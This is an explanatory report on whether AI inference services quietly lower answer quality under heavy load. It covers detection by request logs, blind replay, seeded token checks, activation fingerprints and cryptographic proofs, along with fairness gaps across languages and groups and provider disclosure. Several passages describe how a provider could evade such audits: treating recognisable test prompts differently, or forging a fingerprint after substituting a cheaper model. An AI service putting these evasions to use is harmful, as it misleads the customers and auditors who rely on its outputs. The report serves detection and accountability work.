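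A company could test for changes using its own traffic. It could take a random sample of the requests its app sent at busy hours, resend them at random quiet times, and have graders compare the two answers without knowing which is which. This test would be the hardest for the provider to recognise, because the repeated requests would look like ordinary use. It would also measure performance on the work the company needs done, which a score on random digits does not.

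A provider that recognises test prompts and treats them differently can hide a drop in quality, but is unlikely to create one. A well-designed test that finds worse answers at busy hours is therefore strong evidence that the service degrades under load. If a test with recognisable prompts finds no difference, that result applies only to those prompts. Methods such as *DiFR* (2025), which checks outputs against a shared random seed, give firmer assurance but need information that an outside user rarely has.

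## How can the operator detect or prevent such changes?

The operator of an AI service can see its resource state, which outsiders have to guess from response times and error messages. The operator can log how long a request waited, which server ran it, how many other requests shared the batch, which steps the software skipped and which model wrote the answer. The operator can also control the load, for instance by rerunning a request from a busy period on an idle machine.

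### A record for each request

To use this information, the operator has to store it with the answer. Queue times in one log and model names in another are little help if nobody can match them to the same request. A minimal record could look like this (the values are invented).

| Field | Example | Helps to find |
|---|---|---|
| Model requested, model that answered | Large, Small | Fallbacks |
| Version and precision of the weights | Build 214, 8 bits | Quantised copies |
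| Server pool, chip type, software version | Pool 7, H100, build 0.11 | Faults on some servers only |
| Time in queue, batch size at each step | 3.1 s, 28 to 41 | Effects of load |
| Reasoning limit, tokens used | 2,000, 2,000 | Reasoning cut short |
| Share of the KV cache evicted | 40% | Lost instructions |
| Status of each surrounding step | Search late, filter not run | Missing documents, unchecked answers |
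| Random seed | 88213 | Used to repeat the sampling |

The record has to distinguish "not run" from "passed". Otherwise it repeats the problem with Cloudflare's bot score, where a zero looked like a result.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) identifies which of these fields an operator needs to reproduce a calculation exactly. Repeated runs matched to the last bit when the chip type, software versions, quantisation method, batch size and number of GPUs sharing each layer were the same. Only the batch size changes while a server is running, so the operator has to log one extra two-byte number per step, or about 2 kilobytes for a 1,000-token answer. The operator doesn't need to keep the text of the other requests in the batch, because it doesn't affect the rounding.

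Some software for integer-quantised models was an exception because it added numbers in whatever order the GPU's threads finished, an order that cannot be reproduced from any record of this kind.

### How an average hides a broken server pool

The simplest analysis sorts the records by batch size and compares average quality. It can mislead, because people may ask harder questions at busy hours. An operator can avoid this by assigning requests to servers at random, or by running the same requests in a busy state s and a quiet state s′. The average effect of load is then

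(1/N) Σ [score(xᵢ, s) − score(xᵢ, s′)],

where N is the number of requests and xᵢ is the i-th request.

Splitting the results by server pool also helps, because an overall average can hide a fault in one pool. Suppose a service has 50 equal pools, normally gets 90% of answers right and grades 2,000 answers a day. If one pool breaks and its accuracy falls to 60%, the overall average falls by 0.6 points to 89.4%. That drop is smaller than the standard error of a daily average (0.7 points), so a dashboard that shows only the overall average will look normal.

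The same 2,000 grades include about 40 from the broken pool. A healthy pool's daily score has a standard error of 4.7 points, so a score of 60% is more than six standard errors below the healthy score. Even with a threshold strict enough to allow for 50 comparisons, the operator would probably notice on the first day, without grading any more answers.

The average also doesn't show which customers are affected. If follow-up messages stay on the same server, as they usually did during Anthropic's routing bug, a small group of customers gets most of the bad answers.

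### Finding a drop in quality

Operators can evaluate the live service continuously by sending it test questions with known answers throughout the day. This catches lasting faults, including those confined to one pool of servers if the questions reach every pool. The test questions need the same priority as customers' requests, or they will mostly run when the servers are less busy. The tests can still miss faults that affect other kinds of task, and a model that recovers from single mistakes may pass despite a fault, as Claude did during Anthropic's 2025 bugs.

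The operator can replay real requests and have graders compare the old and new answers blind, as a company can with its own traffic. The operator can make this test more precise by picking requests whose records show stress and rerunning them on an idle reference system with every step switched on. It also needs to rerun requests from quiet hours, because reruns differ even without stress. If graders prefer the rerun in 50% of the quiet pairs but 58% of the stressed ones, stress probably made the answers worse. The operator needs about 300 stressed pairs to distinguish 58% from an even split with 80% power.

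To replay past requests, the operator must store customers' text, which its privacy terms may not allow. Replaying an agent's requests also requires simulated tools, so that the rerun doesn't repeat real actions.

Load tests can find problems before customers do, but they usually measure only response times and errors. A server that lowers its precision under load, like the one Kurz and colleagues built, would do well on such a test because it stays fast while its accuracy falls. A better test is to send the same questions to a copy of the service at different loads, such as 50%, 80%, 100% and 120% of its capacity, and plot accuracy and the share of skipped steps against load. Because the traffic is artificial, the test may miss the causes of trouble in a real surge, such as unusually long prompts or a slow database.

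In a gradual rollout, a new version first gets perhaps 1% of traffic, and the operator compares its answers with the old version's. Both versions run at the same time, so changes in what people ask affect them equally. But if the new version's servers are lightly loaded, they may never form the batches that trigger a bug. The operator should give the new version few enough servers that they are as busy as the old version's, and wait for at least one daily peak before sending it more traffic.

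### Checking an answer token by token

An operator can also check the model's calculations directly, which avoids the noise in grading. *DiFR* runs a reference copy of the model over the original prompt and answer in a single pass. At each position, it computes which token the copy would have generated after the same preceding text. Comparing the texts of two separate runs works less well because one early difference changes everything after it.

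The reference also needs the original random seed. Serving programs such as vLLM sample a token by computing

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

for each candidate i and taking the highest total. Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for the token, T is the temperature and gᵢ is random noise generated from the seed. With the same seed, the reference adds the same noise. It then measures the gap between its own highest total and its total for the token that the server returned.

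Suppose the reference computes a total of 5.4 for "have" and 5.3 for "know". If the server returned "know", the gap is 0.1, which rounding could explain. A token with a total of 2.0 would leave a gap of 3.4, which rounding is unlikely to explain. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the server was honest. The method caps the largest gaps, averages all the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the normal range for honest servers.

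In tests on three open models, with false alarms limited to 1%, the method separated 4-bit weights from the originals almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting an 8-bit KV cache usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, because minor changes like this leave most tokens the same. An operator with per-request records could therefore test one server pool at one busy hour with about ten answers of 500 tokens each. A model can often read an existing answer three to five times as fast as it can write one, so checking 1% of traffic would add about 0.2% to 0.3% to the computing time spent writing answers.

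The method worked less well on Qwen3-30B-A3B when the honest range covered several types of chip. It then could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or a simulated bug that chose at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time. Running the reference on the same chips and software as the server solved this.

Auditors also have to decide which setups count as honest. On this model, Hugging Face's software differed from vLLM about as much as an 8-bit KV cache differs from a normal one, so the researchers left Hugging Face's runs out of the main honest range. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which describes another auditing system built on vLLM, treats 8-bit computation as an attack if the provider promised 16 bits.

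A token check tests only what the model did with its input. If a document search timed out, the reference receives the same prompt without the documents, so the check passes. If the server cut the reasoning short, only the token or two at the cut may look odd. Both problems are easier to find in the request record. *DiFR* does not test speculative decoding, a common speed-up in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check.

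Exact replay replaces the statistical test with a pass-or-fail check. Cankaya's software runs on an ordinary processor and reproduced the rounding of several types of NVIDIA GPU. It did this mostly for individual blocks of a small model, Qwen3-4B, and in one test for the whole model. The software could help an auditor who doesn't own the same chips.

### What prevention costs

Preventing silent changes always means spending more money, taking more time or refusing some requests. For example, a service might be able to handle 10 requests per second and normally receive 5, but receive 12 per second for one hour a day.

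| Measure | Price |
|---|---|
| Reserve capacity for 14 requests per second | 40% more hardware, which is 64% idle outside the peak |
| Let requests queue | Waits of up to 12 minutes, and 24 minutes after the peak to clear the backlog |
| Refuse the excess | At least 2 of every 12 requests refused |
| Use a smaller model that needs half the computation, with a label | At least 4 of every 12 users get the weaker model |

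The figures for refusals and the smaller model are minimums because the server would still be fully loaded at those levels. By the simple queueing formula used earlier, the server would have to refuse 4 of every 12 requests to keep the mean response time to half a second.

The operator can limit how far quality falls under load by setting a fixed minimum. This might rule out precision below 8 bits, set a minimum reasoning budget and protect the system prompt from eviction. Suppose the system can handle 10 normal requests per second, and the lowest permitted quality takes 80% of the normal computation. Then 12 requests per second need as much capacity as 9.6 normal ones, so the system can serve them all. At 13 per second they need as much as 10.4, and the operator has to queue or refuse some of them.

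Labels for degraded modes need almost no computation, but users have to see them. The program that skips a step should set a flag in the response, such as "smaller model" or "documents unavailable", and the app should turn it into a visible notice. The main drawback is that users may retry when they see the notice. If half of the 4 users per second who get weaker answers immediately ask again, arrivals rise from 12 to 14 per second and the overload gets worse. A notice that suggests a better time to retry would help.

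Fail-closed rules lead to more refused requests. The agent in the earlier example, with ten tool calls and 1% of checks late, would have to stop in about 10% of its tasks. If only one of the ten calls can do serious harm, requiring a completed check for that call alone reduces the share of stopped tasks to 1%.

Using batch-invariant kernels for every calculation can prevent changes from rounding, but it is slow. *MarginGate* (2026) proposes rechecking only the tokens at risk of changing. On two small Llama models, varying the batch size changed just 0.32% to 0.59% of tokens, counting only positions before the answers had diverged. Skipping the other tokens can still be unsafe, because the KV cache can drift even while the visible tokens match.

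I expect most services would annoy users least by queueing requests briefly, then giving weaker answers labelled as such, and refusing requests when quality would otherwise fall below the minimum. Services should refuse earlier if a weaker answer would be dangerous.

### Showing a customer which model ran

Inference verification gives a customer or an auditor evidence that the stated model produced an answer. This is useful when the customer distrusts the operator and so cannot rely on the operator's own records.

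TOPLOC, a method from 2025, checks for a changed model or prompt using fingerprints of the model's activations. As the model generates an answer, the server records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the last layer, compresses them and sends them with the answer. A verifier who has the weights then runs the model over the prompt and answer and checks whether the resulting activations are close enough to the recorded ones. An exact match isn't required because rounding changes the activations slightly, but a different model or prompt changes them much more.

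*DiFR* reports that TOPLOC's original rule, which used one threshold for all models, failed to detect quantisation. With thresholds fitted to each model, TOPLOC detected 4-bit weights within a few tokens. *DiFR* introduces its own fingerprint, which compresses the activations with a random projection and needed two tokens to detect 4-bit weights. In the hardest test, an 8-bit KV cache on mismatched chips, this fingerprint needed 7.25 bytes per token for near-perfect detection, compared with 32 for TOPLOC.

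Fingerprints show that the stated model processed the text, but not that it wrote it. A provider could write the answer with a cheaper model and then run the stated model over it to produce the fingerprint. This may still save the provider some money because a model reads text faster than it writes it, although *DiFR* argues that there is no saving because the provider still has to run the correct model. The token check with a shared seed can detect this substitution because it also tests how the server chose each token.

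All these checks need the model's weights, which customers of closed models don't have. Zero-knowledge proofs let customers check a model without them. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them, and later proves that a calculation used those weights.

Cryptographic proofs of a model's run can be slow to produce. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The paper's own method commits to a run in 5.8 milliseconds and checks it in 12.4, but its proofs are larger (3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes) and include some of the weights. It also assumes that different models leave distinguishable traces, whereas zkLLM relies on cryptography.

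In November 2026, Anthropic and outside researchers released FlashProve, a provable inference prototype for mixture-of-experts models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. *Sable* (2026), which describes a competing system, calculates FlashProve's proving time as 0.56 trillionths of a second per active parameter per token. At that rate, a model that uses 20 billion parameters per token would need about 11 seconds on one H100 GPU to prove 1,000 tokens. That could be fast enough for spot checks but not for every chat message.

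FlashProve also proves an integer version of the model, while commercial services run in floating point. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, points out that the two can diverge on long texts or near-ties, so an honest provider may be unable to prove a genuine answer. Song's alternative leaves the serving system unchanged, records its intermediate results and proves a random sample of them within a rounding tolerance. If a share σ of the computation is bad, k random checks find at least one bad piece with probability

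1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ.

If 10% of the computation is bad, 30 random checks will find at least one bad part about 96% of the time. Song uses hundreds of checks because a dishonest provider could retry until the sample missed every bad part.

At Song's default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every answer and still pass. Song argues that realistic shortcuts are larger, since sending a request to a cheaper model makes all of its computation wrong. Lowering the limit to 10% would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work, and one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters already took 450 seconds of GPU time.

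Song's current version does not verify that tool results are true or cover external safety classifiers, so an answer could pass even if its safety filter had timed out. The survey *From Models to Services* (2026) reviews zkLLM, TOPLOC and a method for checking the number of hidden reasoning tokens, and notes that all three need the provider's cooperation.

### Checking companies that host open-weight models

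The developer of an open-weight model can check other companies' services against its own. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, began doing this after users reported large differences between hosts. *DiFR* recounts that some hosts of Kimi K2 matched Moonshot's own service only 61% to 72% of the time on coarse measures of how the model used tools.

Moonshot's original verifier sends a fixed set of conversations to a host and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*. It looks at why each reply ended and at the contents of any tool calls. One measure, F1, combines missed and unnecessary tool calls:

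F1 = 2 · (calls by both) / (calls by host + calls by Moonshot).

If Moonshot's service calls a tool in 500 conversations, the host does so in 450, and 400 of these overlap, F1 is 0.84.

Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader set of six checks, released with Kimi K2.6. One checks that the host enforces the right sampling settings, because wrong settings had caused many of the complaints. Two use images, one tests tool calls, and one has the model write code as an agent. The last is AIME 2025, a set of mathematics problems whose long answers can reveal KV cache bugs and damage from quantisation. Moonshot's service scored 98.4% on it, averaged over 32 attempts.

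The verifier also helps hosts fix mistakes. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a developer used it to debug Kimi K2's tool calls, and recommends versions of the model with updated chat templates, which turn a conversation into the text the model reads. Moonshot now gives hosts early access to new models so they can test their systems before release, and it plans a public leaderboard. Moonshot competes with these hosts for customers, but it has published every check except the coding test, so anyone can rerun the others.

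The suite does not vary the load. A full run took Moonshot about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers, long enough to mix busy and quiet periods at a commercial host. But one of the image checks takes only five minutes, so a host could repeat it hourly and compare the scores with its request records.

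## Does a fairness result measured on an idle system hold under load?

A fairness result measured on an idle system may not hold under load. Load can widen the gap between two groups if degraded answers are worse for one group than for the other, or if one group gets them more often. Researchers have found both effects in experiments, although the direction often depends on the model and on the measure of fairness. No published study appears to have tracked such a gap in a live service while its load changed.

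### Fairness in each resource state

Researchers define fairness in several ways, and each definition can depend on the resource state s. For two groups, A and B,

accuracy gap(s) = P(correct | A, s) − P(correct | B, s),

selection gap(s) = P(selected | A, s) − P(selected | B, s).

The first compares how often the system is right between groups, and the second how often it approves, shortlists or otherwise selects people. A third measure, equalised odds, compares error rates. It requires qualified people in both groups to have the same chance of being wrongly refused, and unqualified people in both groups to have the same chance of being wrongly approved.

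A test on an idle system measures these gaps at only one value of s, and as s changes, some can grow while others shrink. Suppose an overloaded loan system fails closed and refuses everyone. Both groups then have the same selection rate and the same error rates, so the system shows no gap on two of the three measures. But if 70% of group A and 50% of group B would have repaid, the refusals are right for 30% of A and 50% of B, which is an accuracy gap of 20 points. A gap can also shrink because the better-served group starts to get worse answers.

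### Two ways for a gap to grow

Suppose a system is right for 90% of group A and 88% of group B when it is idle, but its degraded answers are right for 87% of A and 76% of B.

| Share of requests degraded | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 88% | 2 points |
| 20% in both groups | 89.4% | 85.6% | 3.8 points |
| 20% in A, 50% in B | 89.4% | 82% | 7.4 points |

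In the second row, the groups meet degraded service equally often, but it harms B more. In the third, B also meets it more often. In general,

gap = gap at rest + q_B · h_B − q_A · h_A,

where q is the share of a group's requests that the system degrades and h is the accuracy the group loses when that happens. Because q and h multiply, the two effects reinforce each other. Unequal harm alone adds 1.8 points to the gap. Unequal exposure alone would add 0.9 points if degraded answers cost both groups 3 points. Together they add 5.4.

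Overall accuracy can hide these changes. If group B made up a tenth of users, overall accuracy would fall only from 89.8% to 88.7% between the first and last rows.

### Early evidence from image models

The idea that compression harms some groups more than others goes back to work on image models at Google. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues reported that pruning, which removes many of a model's weights, barely changed overall accuracy but caused many errors on a small subset of images. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) then tested how compression affected different groups of people. They trained a model to tell whether a celebrity in a photo had blond hair. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images, compared with 14% for other blond people.

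Removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%. The false positive rate (the share of people without blond hair whom the model classified as blond) rose from 0.9% to about 1.4% for men, a relative increase of 49.5%, and from 4.1% to about 4.4% for everyone else, a relative increase of 6.3%. Men still had the lower rate, and the gap between the groups narrowed slightly.

Pruning is also a poor stand-in for load, because developers usually prune a model before they deploy it. Quantisation is closer to what a busy server might do, and 8-bit quantisation changed the majority verdict of 30 models on only about 410 images, compared with 5,057 for pruning. Pruning does not always add bias either. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that, with careful training, models could lose up to about 90% of their weights without becoming more biased.

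### Lower precision in different languages

The evidence from language models is more direct, because research systems already lower the models' precision when a server is busy. In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024) tested models from the AI company Cohere and its research lab. A simple 4-bit method lowered a 103-billion-parameter model's scores by an average of 0.7% in European languages written in Latin script, and 1.9% in Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. A 4-bit method that scales small groups of weights separately reduced these losses to 0.4% and 0.7%.

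The gap was much larger for mathematics on a 35-billion-parameter model. With the better 4-bit method, its score fell by 2.2% in English and by an average of 13.1% in five other languages. On the larger model, however, the score fell slightly more in English (4.4%) than in the other languages (3%). One 8-bit method raised the smaller model's average score outside English by 1.3% on a set of tasks without mathematics.

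Human evaluation showed far more damage than the automatic tests, but almost no difference between scripts. On a set of difficult prompts, judges' preference for the 4-bit version of the large model was 10.6% below an even split in French and Spanish and 10.3% below in Japanese and Korean. Results for individual languages ranged from −4.6% to −16.6%, but with 150 prompts per language, each has a standard error of roughly 8 points.

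Stronger compression produces larger gaps between languages. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Reducing a small Qwen model to 3 bits multiplied its perplexity by 1.35 in English, 3.04 in Japanese and 4.37 in Arabic. French and Spanish did only a little worse than English. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026) found that different model families lost quality in different languages, so script alone does not explain the gaps. It attributes the variation to the models' training data and the way they split text into tokens. An operator therefore cannot assume that a gap measured on one model also applies to its fallback.

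### Lower precision and social bias

The evidence on race, sex and similar characteristics is mixed. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared 10 models with 50 quantised versions on 13 sets of bias tests. After correction for multiple testing, 11.4% of the overall bias scores had changed significantly, about as often for the better as for the worse. Quantisation had almost no effect on the two sets that most resemble real decisions, which concern a person's income or loan repayment.

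Individual answers changed more than the averages. On two multiple-choice sets, 13% to 14% of answers flipped between biased and unbiased even where the overall score did not change significantly. Uncertain answers flipped most often, as in the work by Dutta and colleagues described earlier.

The flips affected groups differently. Across all models, the share of biased answers fell by 1.1% on questions about short people and rose by 1.6% on questions about men. For versions of Qwen2.5-14B, the changes were −10.3% and +7%. Since the direction varied between models, an operator would have to test the exact versions it runs at busy hours. It can also limit the problem by compressing models no further than 8 bits, which significantly changed only about 2% of the overall scores, compared with 9% to 13% for the 4-bit methods.

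Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) are somewhat more pessimistic in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*. In their tests of four models, quantisation tended to make generated answers slightly more stereotyped and less fair, especially at 3 bits or when it also reduced the precision of activations. It also made the models' output less toxic and mostly affected different groups in similar ways.

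### When a small shift crosses a cut-off

A system that makes yes-or-no decisions can treat groups very differently after a change too small to affect its accuracy. Suppose a lender scores 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and approves everyone who scores at least 0.50, which is 500 people in each group. Under load, the system switches to a model that uses less compute and lowers every score by 0.02.

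Group A has 20 people with scores between 0.50 and 0.52, and group B has 100. The system now refuses all of them, so the approval rate falls to 48% in A and 40% in B. The selection gap has grown from 0 to 8 points, although everyone's score changed by the same amount.

Accuracy may not move at all. If half the people near the cut-off would have repaid, the lender makes 10 new mistakes in A and corrects 10 old ones, and does the same with 50 people in B. For a small downward shift δ, the changes in a group are approximately

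change in selection rate = −f · δ,

change in accuracy = f · δ · (1 − 2p),

where f is the density of the group's scores at the cut-off and p is the share of people there who would repay. When p is one half, the second change is zero however many people lose their loans. The error rates do reveal the problem. If 500 people in each group would repay, the share of them who get a wrongful refusal rises by 2 points in A and by 10 in B.

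A late database can have the same effect if the software fills in a default value that moves one group's scores across the cut-off.

Marcuzzi and colleagues provide a possible real example. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to judge whether people described in short profiles had a high income. One 8-bit method lowered the model's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU only from 63.1% to 62.9%. But the gap between men and women in how often the model answered yes rose from 6.1 to 13.8 points. Another 8-bit method reduced the gap to 0.6 points, and a 4-bit method reduced it to 0.2.

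The test had only 200 prompts and the team ran it once. If the prompts were split evenly between men and women, eight changed answers would be enough to move the gap by 7.7 points. The results therefore support the idea that selection rates can change while accuracy stays the same, but they provide little evidence about which methods are fairer.

### Less reasoning, fewer layers

Shorter reasoning can also change a fairness result, and sometimes improves it. In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) gave three reasoning models profiles of real people and asked about each person's income, risk of reoffending or risk of credit card default. The team showed each profile twice, changing only the person's sex or race, and ran every model with thinking on and off.

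Thinking had no consistent effect on the selection gap. The gap grew in four of the nine combinations of model and task, shrank in four and stayed about the same in one, and it never changed by more than 3.5 points. But in all nine, the models gave different answers to the two versions of a profile more often with thinking on (8.6% of pairs overall, compared with 1.7% with it off). An operator who switched thinking off under load would have improved this second measure. The decisions would not necessarily be better, because a model that gives everyone the same answer would also do well on it.

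Other tests found less bias with reasoning on. In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026), reasoning lowered the average rate of biased code from 0.64 to 0.40. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found lower bias scores on a word-association test, but only for some models, and warns that turning reasoning on or off can affect the outcome of a fairness audit.

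These studies mostly compare reasoning with no reasoning, but a busy service might only shorten it. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that reasoning length was a poor predictor of bias. A fairness test at full effort is therefore weak evidence about the same model at low effort, so an operator has to test both.

Early exit, which skips a model's last layers, has narrowed fairness gaps in image models. *Fair Multi-Exit Framework for Facial Attribute Classification* (2023) reports that fairness got worse in the deeper layers. Letting the model stop early reduced its gap in error rates by 74.5%, with an average accuracy loss of less than 1.7%. *Toward Fairness Through Fair Multi-Exit Framework for Dermatological Disease Diagnosis* (2023) applies the same approach to skin disease. Both teams trained their models to be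 fair at each exit, so an operator who skipped layers to save time without such training might not get the same benefit.

Overflow traffic may also run on different chips. Nelaturu, Ravichandran and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fairness Impacts of Hardware Selection in Machine Learning*, found that the choice of hardware can widen accuracy gaps between demographic groups. They attribute this to differences in how models learn, so it is unclear whether moving an already trained model to another chip would have a similar effect.

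### Who gets the degraded answers?

A group can also get worse results than others because the system sends its requests to the weaker model more often. Some services save computation by sending only part of their traffic to a large model, and could send less when capacity is short. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) warns that such routing could unintentionally lower quality for some groups of users.

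Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested a router that first gives every question to a small model, then passes the questions that model is least confident about to a larger one. They used three pairs of models on three tests in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. When the router passed on half of all questions, the share passed on differed between languages by 3 to 30 percentage points. On the reading test with the 30-point difference, the larger model was 26 percentage points more accurate than the small one, so access to it affected accuracy.

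English speakers had the least access to the larger model on average. The router sent it 44% of English questions and 51% to 53% of those in the other languages, because the small model was usually more confident in English. But no language had the least access in all nine cases, and Bangla had the least in three.

Giving every language the same quota removed the difference in access, with almost no effect on overall accuracy. However, the accuracy gap between English and Urdu grew from 13.2 to 14.9 points, as average accuracy rose from 61.1% to 62.5% in English and fell from 47.9% to 47.6% in Urdu. Hossen and colleagues kept the quota fixed in each comparison and did not simulate a busy server.

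Routers that judge difficulty by length can treat people writing in the same language differently. Koul (2026), in *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing*, compared 37,704 sentences by learners of English with corrected versions. A router that sends short texts to weaker models sent the learner's version to a weaker model than the corrected version in 1,272 cases and to a stronger one in 474. Learners often leave out articles and prepositions, which makes their sentences shorter. Routers that used readability or grammatical complexity instead of length tended to favour the learners.

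The router's choices did not measurably reduce quality. Koul also rewrote 279 questions in African American English and Indian English, using a program that applies typical features of each. When the router sent a rewritten question to a weaker model than it chose for the standard version, accuracy was almost the same as at the stronger level. The questions were all short, so more varied lengths might give a different result. The models themselves showed a much larger gap. Claude Opus answered 60.2% of the standard questions correctly, 52.3% of those in African American English and 48.4% of those in Indian English.

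The time of day can also expose people to overload unequally. Suppose a service is overloaded from 2 to 6 p.m. London time in winter. Someone who works from 9 to 5 in New York is at work for all four of those hours, someone with the same schedule in London for three, and someone in Mumbai for none. A test run from one office would miss this difference.

Subscription plans could have a similar effect. Free users of ChatGPT get a smaller model than Plus users at any hour, so a test on an idle system can find that gap if it covers both plans. Load would widen the gap if a provider degraded service for free users before paying customers. These effects of time zones and plans are inferred from how services work, not from measurements of who gets worse answers.

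### The same limit in different languages

A token limit allows less content in some languages than in others. Tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, split English into relatively few because English dominates the text from which developers build them. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, compared translations of the same sentences. With GPT-5's tokeniser, the median African language in the study needed 1.88 times as many tokens as English, Amharic needed 7.4 times as many, and Bambara in the N'Ko script needed 8.9 times as many.

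*Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) divides a limit by this ratio to estimate how much content fits. Suppose an answer takes 500 tokens in English, and an overloaded service lowers its limit from 1,000 tokens to 600.

| Language | Tokens needed | Share that fits in 1,000 | Share that fits in 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 500 | 100% | 100% |
| Median African language | 940 | 100% | 64% |
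| Amharic | 3,700 | 27% | 16% |

A test in English would find no change. In the median African language, an answer that was complete on the idle system would lose its last third. In Amharic, the answer would already have been incomplete on the idle system. Falling back to another model can also change how many tokens each language needs relative to English, because that model may use a different tokeniser.

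Real answers show signs of this effect. In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026), most models had a limit of 1,000 tokens. About 110 answers ended without final punctuation, which suggests they hit the limit, and 69% of these were in Norwegian rather than English.

Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Mind the Cap*, gave two models mathematics problems in German, Thai and Swahili under different computation limits. They compared working in the original language with translating into English, and the measured gap between the two approaches changed by up to 57 points depending on the limit. This is among the clearest evidence that a gap measured with one amount of computation may not hold with another, although the researchers set the limits themselves and no server was under stress.

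Time limits work similarly. If load halves the speed at which a service generates tokens, half as many fit before the deadline, and responses in the languages that need the most tokens run out of time first. Speculative decoding may add to the difference, because it saves less time when the small model predicts the next tokens poorly. *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding* (2025) found that the share of accepted predictions differed by 13% between the best and worst languages on a mathematics test. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) reports that one pair of Qwen models showed almost no speed-up for most languages with little training data.

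### How to measure a gap under load

When engineers who design serving systems test "fairness" under load, they usually mean fair treatment of requests. *FairBatching* (2025) measures how many requests meet their response-time targets, and *Cascade* (2026) compares service for short and long requests. The *Cascade* comparison could matter for languages that need more tokens for the same text, but it concerns speed, not answer quality.

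An operator could measure the gap in answers by estimating h and q separately. To estimate h, the harm to each group, the operator could run the load test from the previous section with matched test cases, such as professional translations of the same questions or applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. Sending the cases in random order would expose each group to the same conditions. The test runs on a copy of the service, so it does not degrade decisions about real people.

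Measuring how much the gap between groups changes from rest to load takes more data than measuring a simple drop in accuracy. In the invented example, the gap grows by 9 points when the system degrades every request, and the operator needs about 475 answers per group in each state to detect this with 80% power. If the system degrades only 20% of requests, the gap grows by 1.8 points and the operator needs about 10,000 answers per group in each state. Using the same cases in both states would reduce these numbers.

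To find q, the operator would count how many of each group's real requests went to a smaller model, had a lower token limit or had a step skipped. Operators can get these counts from request records for languages, regions and subscription plans. They often don't know their users' race or sex, so for those groups they may be able to measure the harm these changes cause but not how often the changes affect each group.

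An outside tester can send matched requests at the same moment, such as the same question in English and Thai or the same prompt from a free and a paid account, and repeat this at busy and quiet hours. Problems that affect both requests equally cancel out when the responses are compared. This would show whether the gap in quality changes between busy and quiet hours, but not whether it changes because one kind of request is degraded more often or because the same degradation harms it more.

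For systems that approve or refuse people, the operator should also record the scores behind the decisions. Charting these scores by group shows how many people in each group are just above the cut-off, and so which group would lose the most approvals if load lowered the scores slightly.

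## What are users and auditors told, and what does the law require?

Users can often find out which model a provider says it used, but rarely whether a busy server shortened the reasoning, lowered the precision or skipped a step. No law appears to require a label on each affected answer. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on logging, accuracy and providing information that could cover the effects of heavy load, although none mentions it. The main duties do not apply until December 2027.

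Someone who relies on an answer may need to know which model produced it, what settings were used, and which searches and checks actually ran. An auditor also needs to know whether a published score or an explanation still describes the system that gave the answer.

### What providers disclose now

Most APIs return a model name with each answer. The name reveals a switch to another model only if it refers to the model that ran, not the one the customer requested. It stays the same if the provider runs the same model at lower precision or gives it less time to reason.

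Chatbot users may have to ask which model they are using. In March 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying ChatGPT users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The smaller model did not appear in the model menu. OpenAI had said in October 2025 that ChatGPT would continue to tell users which model was active if they asked, but people who don't suspect a switch have no reason to ask. In Codex, by contrast, OpenAI offers users a smaller model when they reach 90% of a five-hour limit, so they can decide before the model changes.

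Some APIs also return a configuration fingerprint, a code that changes when the provider changes the system behind a model. OpenAI introduced one, called system_fingerprint, in 2023 for developers who wanted repeatable answers. If a provider sent its overflow traffic to servers with a different configuration, a developer might see two codes alternate. The developer could not tell from the codes what differed, and there would be no reason for the code to change if only the batch size did.

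Status pages report incidents, but often vaguely. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI posted a notice titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance*. In the first update, OpenAI named three parts of the API and said it was investigating "a potential issue". It did not give a cause or say whether "degraded" meant slow responses, errors or worse answers. A customer could not have used the update to identify the affected requests.

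| Disclosure | Load effect it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model name in the response | A switch to another model | Lower precision, shorter reasoning, skipped steps |
| Configuration fingerprint | Overflow to servers with another configuration | Batch size, and what the difference was |
| Changelog | A lasting change the provider knows about | Switches that last minutes, undiscovered faults |
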